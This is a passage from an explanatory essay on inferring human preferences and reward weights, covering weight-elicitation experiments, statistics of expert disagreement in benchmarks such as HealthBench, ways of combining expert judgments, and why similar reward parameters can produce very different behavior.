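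The students had learned the weights better than their guesses suggest. Their regression weights correlated 0.97 with the true ones, but predictions from a student's regression weights correlated only 0.80 with that student's guesses, because the guesses were inconsistent. The rule correlated 0.97 with the prices, which included random error. Multiplying the three gives 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.75, almost exactly the accuracy of the guesses. This supports the view that a regression can remove random error from people's judgments.

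Three of the nine students gave rankings and ratios that didn't fit their own guesses. All three ranked cut first, although their guesses showed that they had learned the rule. John and Edwards suggest that the students may have been drawing on what they knew about real diamonds. If so, they gave a sensible answer to the question of what determines a diamond's worth, and the match was low because they misunderstood which diamonds the question meant.

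In a second experiment, eight other students learned one of two rules in which the attributes were correlated. John and Edwards compared eight ways of estimating the weights, including asking how much money a given improvement was worth and how much of the most important attribute would make up for it.

Four of the students learned a rule with weights of 0, 60, 20 and 40, for diamonds whose color and clarity usually rose together. All eight methods did well, with median correlations between 0.94 and 1.00, partly because of this link between color and clarity. Moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the prices, so even poor weights can score well.

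The other four students learned weights of 30, 80, 10 and 60, for diamonds whose clarity fell as color rose and whose carat fell as cut rose. Each diamond's ratings therefore added up to about 20, so equal weights correlated only 0.28 with the prices. Two of the four students never learned the rule well. Only one gave good weights under all eight methods, and for the other three, a model that used color alone matched the rule at least as well. John and Edwards call the comparison of methods inconclusive because there were so few students.

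The experiments avoid the inverse crime because real people made the guesses in whatever way they liked. They show that people can often report weights they have recently learned, at least when there are four attributes and the attributes don't conflict. John and Edwards go further and say the results support the belief that weights elicited from clients define a "true" preference function. But a price, like the diagnoses in Oskamp's study, is a fact, and a student could know that carat affects it most and still want a small diamond with a beautiful cut. Their claim that accuracy in the laboratory is a necessary condition for accuracy in harder decisions is better supported.

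### Teaching people how to choose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the points in the driving game, then taught some of them how to turn those points into choices. They wanted people to choose the way the method assumes, whereas other researchers try to make the assumption more realistic.

They tried several interventions. One showed the total reward or regret of each path on the screen, which is impossible outside an experiment because it requires knowing the true reward. Another trained people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose. A third changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage people to choose by total reward, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage them to choose by regret. The table shows how often each rule correctly predicted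 people's choices.

| Intervention | Rule encouraged | Control group | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Total reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Total reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Total reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
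| Different question | Total reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Different question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training had a large effect, and training in total reward carried over to a new game with different points. The effect of wording was smaller and harder to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly shifted people toward regret instead. The groups were small after the researchers excluded many participants for inattention or poor understanding of the game. There were about 40 people per group when testing the numbers on the screen and 9 or 10 when testing the other interventions.

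This arguably improves measurement. People asked "Which path do you prefer?" could judge either the three squares in the clip or the trip as a whole, so two people who want the same thing can give opposite answers. Clear instructions remove that ambiguity, as they do in any test. The points in the game also stayed the same, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check whether the method recovered them. Rewards learned from people trained in regret produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group.

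The case against is strongest for the people trained in total reward. Their final question was which path had the highest score so far, and the training told them not to pick a path because the van looked likely to do better later, so someone could answer every question correctly while preferring the other path. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, they gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. Although their choices agreed better with the assumed rule, rewards learned from those choices produced near-optimal driving less often than rewards learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known difficulty in identifying rewards from totals.

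The training can change what the researchers are measuring if people don't already have a reward to consult. In the driving game, people have just learned the points, so an answer about the score so far is still evidence about those points, even though it isn't a preference. A patient comparing medical replies has no list of points. If a company trains her to choose the reply that "reflects better decision-making" and its practice examples all favor short replies, she may learn to value brevity more, much as people can pick up a model's opinions from its suggestions. The method would then recover the company's preference from her choices. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because the researchers supplied the reward themselves.

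Some ways of influencing people are easier to defend. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the real limitations of the system they are judging. This changes their choices by correcting false beliefs, and they still decide for themselves how much speed or safety matters.

Researchers could test whether training changes preferences by teaching two groups of patients different rules, then inferring each group's weights with the rule it had learned. If the training affected only how patients expressed their preferences, the two sets of weights should be similar, and they should also predict which replies untrained patients choose when they need the advice. If the weights differed, either the training had changed what patients wanted or at least one group hadn't followed its rule. Checking how well each rule predicted the choices of the group that learned it would help distinguish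 these two explanations.

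## Disagreement among experts

An accurate record of one expert's preferences may still be a poor target if other experts would have written something different. Suppose one physician gives accuracy, safety and brevity weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a colleague gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A method that infers the first physician's weights exactly has a cosine similarity of 1 with those weights but 0.78 with the colleague's, so its score depends on which physician the researchers asked.

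If experts disagree widely, the representativeness premise fails, because one expert can't represent all the others. But agreement among them doesn't prove the premise, because physicians can agree and still want something different from what patients want.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. Suppose two physicians decide whether each of 100 replies warns adequately about alcohol:

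| | Second physician says yes | Second physician says no |
|---|---|---|
| First physician says yes | 60 | 15 |
| First physician says no | 10 | 15 |

They agree on 75 replies. But both say yes most of the time, so they would often agree by luck. The first says yes to 75 percent of replies and the second to 70 percent. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed that:

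κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.38

Fleiss' kappa applies the same formula to more than two judges. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of judges who agree on a case, averaged over all cases, and the chance agreement is calculated from how often the judges as a group gave each answer.

Kappa can be misleading when almost all the answers are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters had 97 percent agreement on one such item but a kappa of only 0.027, because chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement.

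Researchers often measure agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items being scored. If experts score replies and the value is 0.27, then 27 percent of the variation comes from the replies and the rest from the experts. Some versions also count differences in strictness as disagreement, so they fall when one physician always scores two points lower than another, even though the two sets of scores correlate perfectly.

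These statistics usually measure how consistently experts apply a criterion, not whether they would have chosen it. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task. Two other people with the same expertise then checked 1,127 answer-criterion pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.912. One criterion requires a report to state that breaching a vaccine fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Two finance experts can easily agree on whether a report says this, even if one of them would never have put it in the rubric. To test whether the criteria are representative, a second expert would have to write a separate rubric for the same task.

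Tkachenko and colleagues report a much lower figure for the same benchmark. When people without the relevant expertise re-marked 367 criteria, they matched the experts' labels 64.0 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. GPT-5 mini had a kappa of 0.46 with the experts on the same criteria. The non-experts' low agreement suggests that people need professional knowledge to apply the criteria, and that non-experts would be a poor standard for checking an automated grader. It doesn't show that experts disagree.

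### How unreliable ratings lower a correlation

When experts' scores are inconsistent, even a very good method will correlate poorly with them. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between an inferred specification and the physicians' view is 0.9. If the inferred scores have a reliability of 0.9 and one physician's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.60. Averaging the scores of k physicians, whose scores each have reliability r, gives a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so using three physicians would raise the reliability to 0.75 and the observed correlation to about 0.74.

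Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. The result can be very unstable. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* found corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. The formula also assumes the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If shared errors have inflated the correlation, the correction raises it further.

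The correction also depends on what the researchers count as error. If they estimate reliability by comparing different physicians, all disagreement counts as error, including differences in what the physicians value. The corrected figure then measures how well the method matches the average of many physicians. To measure how well it matches one physician's view, they need to know how consistent she is with herself. Suppose her scores correlate 0.8 with her own scores a month later but only 0.5 with a colleague's. An observed correlation of 0.60 then corrects to 0.71 for her own view and 0.89 for the average physician's.

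### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for OpenAI's medical benchmark. In each judgment, a physician decided whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and 94 percent of the cases had exactly two judges. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

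Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual voting patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few outliers were not the cause. Missing information had a much clearer effect. Physicians had separately classified the uncertainty in the patient's question for 8,526 of the cases.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disputed | Odds of a dispute, relative to no uncertainty |
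|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

A plausible explanation for this pattern is that physicians fill in missing context differently. If someone asks how much acetaminophen is safe without giving an age, one physician may picture an adult and another a child. When the medical evidence itself is unclear, both can agree that a good reply should say so. But the analysis compares different questions and does not adjust for the criteria the physicians applied. If questions with missing context also tend to have vaguer criteria, the criteria could account for some of the difference. A better test would add the missing details to the same questions and have new physicians judge the replies.

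Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variation in the judgments among its sources. They attribute 15.8 percent to the criterion and 2.4 percent to how lenient the physician was. They interpret the remaining 81.8 percent as inconsistency in how physicians respond to particular cases, and conclude that much of the disagreement is structural.

The remaining 81.8 percent of the variation can't all be disagreement, because the model has no term for the individual case. Suppose one reply tells a patient to call an ambulance, another doesn't, and every physician agrees that only the first meets the criterion. The judgments differ because the replies differ, but the model would include much of this variation in the 81.8 percent.

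Their other figures allow a rough correction. When two physicians judge a case yes or no, the variance of their answers is 0.5 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. Pairs of physicians disagree about 22% of the time on average, so disagreement contributes about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.181.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 0.029 | 16% |
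| Real differences between cases on the same criterion | 0.042 | 23% |
| Disagreement between physicians, including leniency | 0.110 | 61% |

Disagreement is still the largest source of variation, but it accounts for about 61 percent rather than more than 80 percent. The reliability of a single judgment is therefore about 0.39, and on any one criterion it drops to about 0.28, or 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.110). A method could therefore match the physicians fairly often just by learning which criteria replies usually meet, without learning to tell good replies from bad ones.

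The table of disputed cases doesn't have this problem, because it counts disputes directly. Borgohain and Mariathas note that the type of uncertainty explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disputes. That figure is low partly because, with two judges per case, luck plays a large part in whether they differ. If half the cases had a 10 percent chance of a dispute and the other half 35 percent, even someone who knew each case's exact chance could explain only 9 percent of the variation.

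### Whether agreement limits a model's score

A model can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, though many researchers assume it can't. Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions and each is independently right 80 percent of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. A model that is always right agrees with each of them 80 percent of the time, and with the majority vote of three such experts about 90 percent of the time.

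Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed this with simulations. Two simulated annotators applied the same rule with a lot of random error, and a model learned from their labels. The average kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, because the model learned the rule without the noise. The model could also exceed the annotators' agreement when they had different thresholds for saying yes. It was more likely to fall short when it lacked information that the annotators used. Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 real systems that exceeded the agreement between annotators.

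High agreement between experts does not guarantee that a good model can agree with them as often, because the experts' mistakes may not be independent. If two experts are each right 80 percent of the time but always make the same mistakes, they agree 100 percent of the time. A model that is always right would agree with each of them only 80 percent of the time, while a model that copies their mistakes would get a perfect score.

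Disagreement among experts limits how closely a model can match their ratings, but the limit depends on the target. For a correlation with experts' average ratings, the limit is the square root of the average's reliability, provided the model doesn't share the raters' errors. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, but with about seven ratings per image, the average was reliable enough to allow a correlation of 0.74. The model's correlation with the average was 0.26, about 35 percent of that limit. Using 0.138 as the limit would wrongly suggest that the model had far surpassed people.

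*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates the limit on a model's agreement with human ratings from how well one person's ratings correlate with the group average. It notes that models may exceed this figure because it is only an estimate. But a model can also exceed it by being more accurate than one person. For example, if three people each have a reliability of 0.5, one person's ratings correlate 0.82 with the group average, which includes that person's own ratings, while a perfect model's ratings would correlate 0.87.

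Comparing a model with people can also mislead when they are measured against different targets. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) had four people label images that a model also scored. The model's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, about the same as the people's average of 0.53 with each other. Its kappa with the majority was 0.73, higher than between any two people. This doesn't show that the model was better than the people, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's labels. A fair comparison would measure how well each person matches the majority of the others.

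Experts also disagreed in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). At least three experts chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.43), and 57.8 percent of the votes were unanimous. Agreement would probably have been higher on ordinary reports, because the researchers deliberately kept pairs in which both reports were good.

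Lv and colleagues call 71.4 percent a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their rubric generator picked the preferred report 65.7 percent of the time, which they describe as closing most of the gap. But they scored it against majority votes, and the same rate of agreement is compatible with very different limits. If experts vote independently, these are the two extremes:

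| How the experts differ | Two experts agree | Best possible match with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| On every pair, each expert has an 83% chance of choosing the better report | 71.4% | 92% |
| Experts all agree on 43% of pairs and are evenly divided on the rest | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The proposed upper bound is right only in the extreme case where experts are either unanimous or evenly divided on each pair. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The generator has covered almost three-quarters of the distance from there to 71.4 percent, but only a little over a third of the distance to 92 percent. It is too early to conclude, as Lv and colleagues do, that ambiguous pairs cause most of its remaining errors.

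Three votes per pair can't distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same share of unanimous votes. Five votes per pair could, because the experts would split three to two on about 20 percent of pairs in the first case and 36 percent in the second.

### Error, different readings and different values

Suppose a physician marks a chatbot's reply as lacking an adequate warning about alcohol, and her colleagues disagree. She may have overlooked the warning, which is an error. She may take "adequate" to mean that the reply must give a maximum number of drinks, which is a different reading of the criterion. Or she may think that no warning is adequate unless the chatbot refuses to discuss doses with people who drink, which reflects different values. Rereading the reply would let her correct the error, and clearer wording would settle the reading, but neither would change her values.

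Error can be substantial even among specialists. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis both times for only 53 percent of cases of atypia, a borderline condition. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement comes from this kind of inconsistency. Experts can also depart from their own stated rules, which adds to disagreement without reflecting any difference in values.

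Disagreements that arise because experts read a rubric differently can often be fixed. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 when they rated the safety of simulated mental health conversations. The clinicians had practiced using the rubric together, and its designers had narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed sequence.

Clinicians in a similar study agreed much less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities after 90 minutes of joint training. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, with the lowest for how well a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. On this quality, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, while another's scores averaged 3.8.

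Interviews showed why the psychiatrists' scores differed. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one thought it was enough for the reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed about values and that better measurement would not resolve the disagreement.

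This is convincing for the chatbot's limits, but less so for the study as a whole. The study's intraclass correlation counts differences in strictness, so low values don't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists preferred different replies. The interviews took place after the scoring, so some of the explanations may be rationalizations. Jafari and colleagues also argue that the strictest psychiatrist was consistent, because the same person gave the highest scores for potential harm. But in one place they say that 5 is the best score for every quality, and in another that a high score means more harm. If 5 was the best score, the psychiatrist who was strictest about quality was the most lenient about harm, which doesn't fit their account.

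A rubric writer could easily raise agreement on the chatbot's limits by requiring an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI. Both psychiatrists would then mark most replies the same way, even though they still disagreed about whether the reminder matters, because the writer would have settled that question for them. High agreement on a carefully worded rubric can therefore hide a disagreement about values.

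### Combining experts into one target

Researchers usually reduce random error by averaging ratings. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a single expert's ratings of simulated counseling sessions had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales. By the formula for the reliability of an average, a panel of eight to ten such experts would have a reliability of roughly 0.67 to 0.78. Another panel would therefore probably arrive at a similar average, but that average may not match any individual expert's view.

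Suppose half of all physicians give accuracy, safety and brevity weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other half give them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The average is 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. A larger panel would estimate these average weights more precisely, but no physician holds them. If a method perfectly recovers either group's weights, their cosine similarity to the average is 0.79, which is lower than the 0.90 for equal weights of 1/3, which require no inference.

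The average weights may still be a reasonable compromise. For example, among three equally safe replies, one might score 10 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, another 2 for accuracy and 10 for brevity, and the third 7 on both. The average weights select the third reply, which is every physician's second choice.

Averaging experts' preferences works badly when the experts dislike the middle option. Suppose one physician wants a chatbot to give complete dosing instructions, and another wants it to give none and refer patients to a pharmacist. Both think partial instructions are the most dangerous option. Asked how much detail they want on a scale from 0 to 10, they answer 10 and 0. The average is 5, which corresponds to the partial instructions they both consider worst.

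A majority vote avoids values that nobody chose on a single item, but it can still produce a rubric that nobody wants. Suppose three physicians each think a reply can cover only two of three topics before it becomes too long to be useful:

| | Maximum dose | Alcohol warning | When to seek help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician | Include | Include | Leave out |
| Second physician | Include | Leave out | Include |
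| Third physician | Leave out | Include | Include |
| Majority | Include | Include | Include |

The majority rubric requires all three topics, so all three physicians would find the resulting reply too long. A vote on complete rubrics would avoid this, but here it would end in a three-way tie. Voting also discards the minority's view and the size of the majority. In Lv and colleagues' data, a report that won two votes to one counted as preferred just as a unanimous winner did, and about 42 percent of the votes were split.

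Experts can instead discuss their differences and write one rubric together. Discussion resolves errors and different readings better than voting does, because someone who overlooked a warning can go back and look, and a group can agree on what "adequate" means. But the joint rubric doesn't show who disagreed or why. If a senior physician persuades her colleagues to drop an item, the result looks the same as if they had never wanted it. Researchers can preserve this information by having each expert write a rubric alone first and publishing those rubrics with the joint one.

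Researchers can also keep several targets, which preserves differences in values that an average would erase. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reviews work that records the full spread of answers to each question or models each annotator separately. For the two groups of physicians above, a method would get one score for how well it recovers the accuracy-focused weights and another for the brevity-focused ones.

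Treating each expert's specification as a separate target loses the benefit of averaging out errors, so one physician's oversight can look like a distinct point of view. Reporting only the best match would also make a method look better than it is, because with enough experts, one of their specifications will probably resemble almost any output. And a hospital would still need a rule for choosing which reply to send to patients.

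The best way to combine experts' judgments depends on why they disagree, which researchers can find out in stages. They could have each physician score some replies twice to estimate random error, then clarify the criteria and add any missing details about the patients. If the physicians still split between accuracy and brevity, a larger panel would show how many favor each, but not which is better for patients. Patients could compare the two kinds of reply, and if they also split, the chatbot could ask each patient which kind they want.

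## Why similar parameters need not mean similar behavior

Even if an expert's weights record exactly what patients want, a high cosine similarity to those weights is useful only if it means that the chatbot will send the right replies. This is the measure premise. It can fail because very different weights can lead to the same behavior, which gives a correct inference a low score. It can also fail when a small difference in weights changes the chatbot's replies, so an inference that serves patients much worse can still score high.

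### Different parameters, same behavior

Multiplying every weight by 10 doesn't change which reply scores highest, but it moves the weights a long way. The straight-line distance from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 5, 3 and 2 is 5.5. The distance from 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to −0.05, −0.03 and −0.02 is only 0.12, even though these two sets rank replies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, reject plain distance for this reason. Cosine similarity handles both cases correctly, giving 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

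Cosine can fail on tasks with several steps, where a reward function scores each step separately. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change the reward for every step without changing the best behavior, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a difference of potentials to the reward for taking action a and moving from s to the next state s′:

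R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ (gamma) is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Over three steps, the added terms come to:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

When the discounted shaping terms are added up over a trip, every potential cancels except the first and the last. The first, Φ₀, depends only on the starting point, so no later choice can affect it. The last shrinks toward zero as the trip gets longer, provided γ is below 1. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) notes that any other kind of added term will change the best behavior for some reward in some environment.

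The delivery car from the earlier example can take a direct road worth 45 points or a coin road worth 40. Suppose a designer gives cars on the coin road their 50 points for reaching the destination when they enter the road instead. The roads are one-way, so a car that enters the coin road must reach the destination, and its total is still 40. This change is shaping with γ = 1 and a potential of 50 on the coin road and 0 elsewhere. The car takes the direct road under either reward, but if the coin is on the second square, the two lists of rewards for all 16 moves have a cosine similarity of only 0.48.

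Skalse and colleagues describe one more harmless change. Suppose a road is wet half the time. One reward subtracts 2 points for driving on it when it is wet, and another subtracts 1 point whatever the weather. Both subtract 1 point on average, so a car that maximizes its average total behaves the same under either reward. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies (rules for what to do in each state) the same way exactly when they differ only by positive rescaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution. Redistribution is harmless only while the odds stay the same. If it starts to rain every day, the first reward subtracts twice as much as the second for driving on the road.

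When two features always occur together, different weights can produce the same choices. Suppose a medical reply's scores for accuracy and for citing a current guideline always have the same value x. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.8x + 0.2x = x, and so do weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The cosine between these two sets of weights is 0.47, but they rank every reply the same way. Choices between such replies can't show which weights are right, so statisticians call the weights unidentifiable.

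*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. The researchers simulated drivers on a map of 714 road segments based on Shanghai's. Each driver had weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency, measured by fuel use, a comfort cost and travel time. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together. For a driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights produced the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties, even though they included a weight for sustainability that the driver did not have.

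The two sets of weights were not fully equivalent. On random pairs of routes, many of them poor, the inferred weights agreed with the driver's 95 percent of the time. They would also lead to different routes if fuel use and travel time stopped rising and falling together, for instance because the fastest road now burned the most fuel. Whether the low parameter score matters therefore depends on whether conditions will change. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues showing that data from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. For the medical chatbot, researchers could write some accurate replies without citations and some inaccurate ones with them.

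### When crude weights are good enough

Feature weights can matter little even when the features don't match perfectly. John and Edwards trace this finding to a 1938 paper by Wilks and say that researchers have rediscovered it many times since. They cite Dawes and Corrigan's 1974 paper, among others, for the conclusion that almost any set of weights gives acceptable results when features are uncorrelated or positively correlated. Decision researchers call this the flat maximum. On a graph of how well each set of weights predicts, the peak is so flat that other weights do nearly as well as the best ones.

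If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the scores from two sets of weights equals the cosine similarity of the weights. When the features are correlated, the correlation between the scores can differ from the cosine similarity. The table shows how closely scores from two other sets of weights correlate with scores from the expert's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

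| Correlation between each pair of features | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

As in the diamond-pricing experiments, equal weights do nearly as well as the correct weights when features are positively correlated, but much worse when features are negatively correlated.

The flat maximum also makes matching a particular weight a poor goal. In an example from John and Edwards, the true weights are 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18, and the features are uncorrelated. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 match the largest weight exactly, and their scores correlate 0.978 with the true scores. Weights of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12 miss the largest weight, but their scores correlate slightly better, at 0.983. Correlating the weights instead of the scores, as some studies do, can be an even worse test. The pairs (0.9999,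 0.0001) and (0.5001, 0.4999) correlate perfectly, although the first gives one feature almost no weight and the second weights both almost equally.

John and Edwards argue against treating errors in inferred weights as mostly harmless, because people choose only among the better options. Nobody needs weights to reject a reply that is worse than another in some way and better in none, such as one that is less accurate, less safe and longer. Once those replies are removed, any remaining reply that beats another on one feature must lose to it on a different one. The features of the remaining replies therefore tend to be negatively correlated, and crude weights do badly in that situation. John and Edwards cite a proof by McClelland that the best option by equal weights can be worth substantially less than the best option by the true weights.

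The choice between replies A and B depends entirely on the weights. Suppose researchers test a method on 100 replies, many of them bad on every feature. The inferred scores will correlate well with the expert's because both sets of weights put the bad replies at the bottom. But a chatbot that can already write decent replies has to choose among the top few, and the correlation is weak evidence that the inferred weights rank those as the expert would.

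### Similar parameters, different behavior

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give a simple example of the opposite failure. A robot drives to a goal at constant speed along smooth curves. Wide turns make the path longer, and tight ones make it jerkier. The user gives equal weights of 0.5 to path length and jerkiness, both of which count as costs. Two estimates of these weights are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions:

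| Inferred weights (length, jerkiness) | Cosine with user's weights | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

For the first goal, overrating length does more than six times as much harm as overrating jerkiness, but when the goal moves, overrating length does no harm. The cosine is the same in all these cases because it doesn't depend on which paths are available.

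Regret changes this way because a small change in weights usually doesn't affect the choice unless it crosses a threshold. Suppose the inferred weights for the medical replies move gradually from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 toward 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The chatbot keeps sending reply B, with no regret, until the weights reach about 0.63, 0.24 and 0.14, where their cosine with the true weights is 0.98. Just past that point, the chatbot switches to reply A and the regret jumps to 0.7. The threshold depends on which replies are available.

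To see how common the problem is, Wilde and Alonso-Mora used three planning tasks: the curved paths with a third feature for closeness to people, a driving simulation with four features, and a drink-serving robot arm with eight. They drew 100 random sets of weights, treating some as users' true weights and all 100 as possible estimates of each user's weights. Across 1,000 combinations of user and situation per task, they measured how well cosine predicted relative reward, and how well relative reward in one situation predicted relative reward in others. The table shows average correlations, first between the values and then between their ranks.

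| Task | Cosine and relative reward | Same, by rank | Training and test reward | Same, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved paths | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The averages cover very different cases. In the driving task, the correlation between cosine and relative reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 across individual combinations. For one user on the curved paths, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 reached less than a quarter of the normalized reward.

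Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that neither cosine nor reward in training is a reliable indicator. This is fair for cosine but too strong for reward in training, since the correlations for serving drinks are high and a rank correlation of 0.76 for driving isn't weak. A low correlation can also occur when people lose little. In some situations, nearly every estimate with a cosine above 0.5 performed close to the best possible, so there was almost no difference in performance for cosine to predict. The estimates were also random, and a method that learns from data would usually come closer to the truth. The experiment therefore shows that cosine is a poor guide to reward, but not how much reward a typical learned estimate loses.

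### How large the loss can be

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also state a much worse-sounding theorem, that the difference between the best reward and the reward the robot collects is unbounded for any cosine below 1, however close. A short derivation shows when this can be true.

Let w* be the true weights and w′ the inferred ones, and let φ* and φ′ be the features of the outcomes that each selects. The regret is w* · (φ* − φ′). Because w′ selects φ′, it must score φ′ at least as high as φ*, so w′ · (φ* − φ′) is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the regret can't make the total smaller:

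regret ≤ (w* − w′) · (φ* − φ′) ≤ ‖w* − w′‖ · ‖φ* − φ′‖

The last step holds because the dot product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths. For the medical replies, with inferred weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three quantities are 0.7, 1.1 and 1.32.

The loss is therefore bounded whenever the features are. The theorem needs features that can grow without limit, such as the length of a path in unlimited space. Scores from 0 to 10 can't do that. Since rescaling w′ doesn't change what it selects, the limit can also be written in terms of the cosine:

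regret ≤ ‖w*‖ · √(1 − cosine²) · ‖φ* − φ′‖

With three features scored from 0 to 10, the last factor is at most 17.3. The regret is then at most 3.3 points for a cosine of 0.95, 1.5 for 0.99 and 0.48 for 0.999. These are worst cases, but they show that a sizable loss is possible even when the cosine looks excellent.

A small loss in points can also be a large share of what could have been lost. If replies A and B are the only ones available, a chatbot that sends A makes the worst possible choice, yet its regret is only 0.7 on a 10-point scale and its relative reward is 0.91. Relative reward also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to every reply's score would raise it from 0.91 to 0.99 without changing the chatbot's behavior. A better measure divides the regret by the difference between the best and worst available outcomes, which gives 1 here, the maximum.

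Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that an estimate can do well in training and still collect almost none of the available reward in some new situation. This can happen even with bounded features, but it depends on the estimate. When all weights are positive and no feature is negative, the relative reward has a floor, which can be calculated by dividing each true weight by its inferred weight, then dividing the smallest ratio by the largest. If the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the inferred weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ratios are 0.71, 1.5 and 2, and the floor is 0.36. If the inferred weight for brevity were 0.001 instead of 0.1, its ratio would be 200 and the floor would be close to zero. The dangerous estimates are those that give almost no weight to something the person cares about, perhaps because it made no difference in training.

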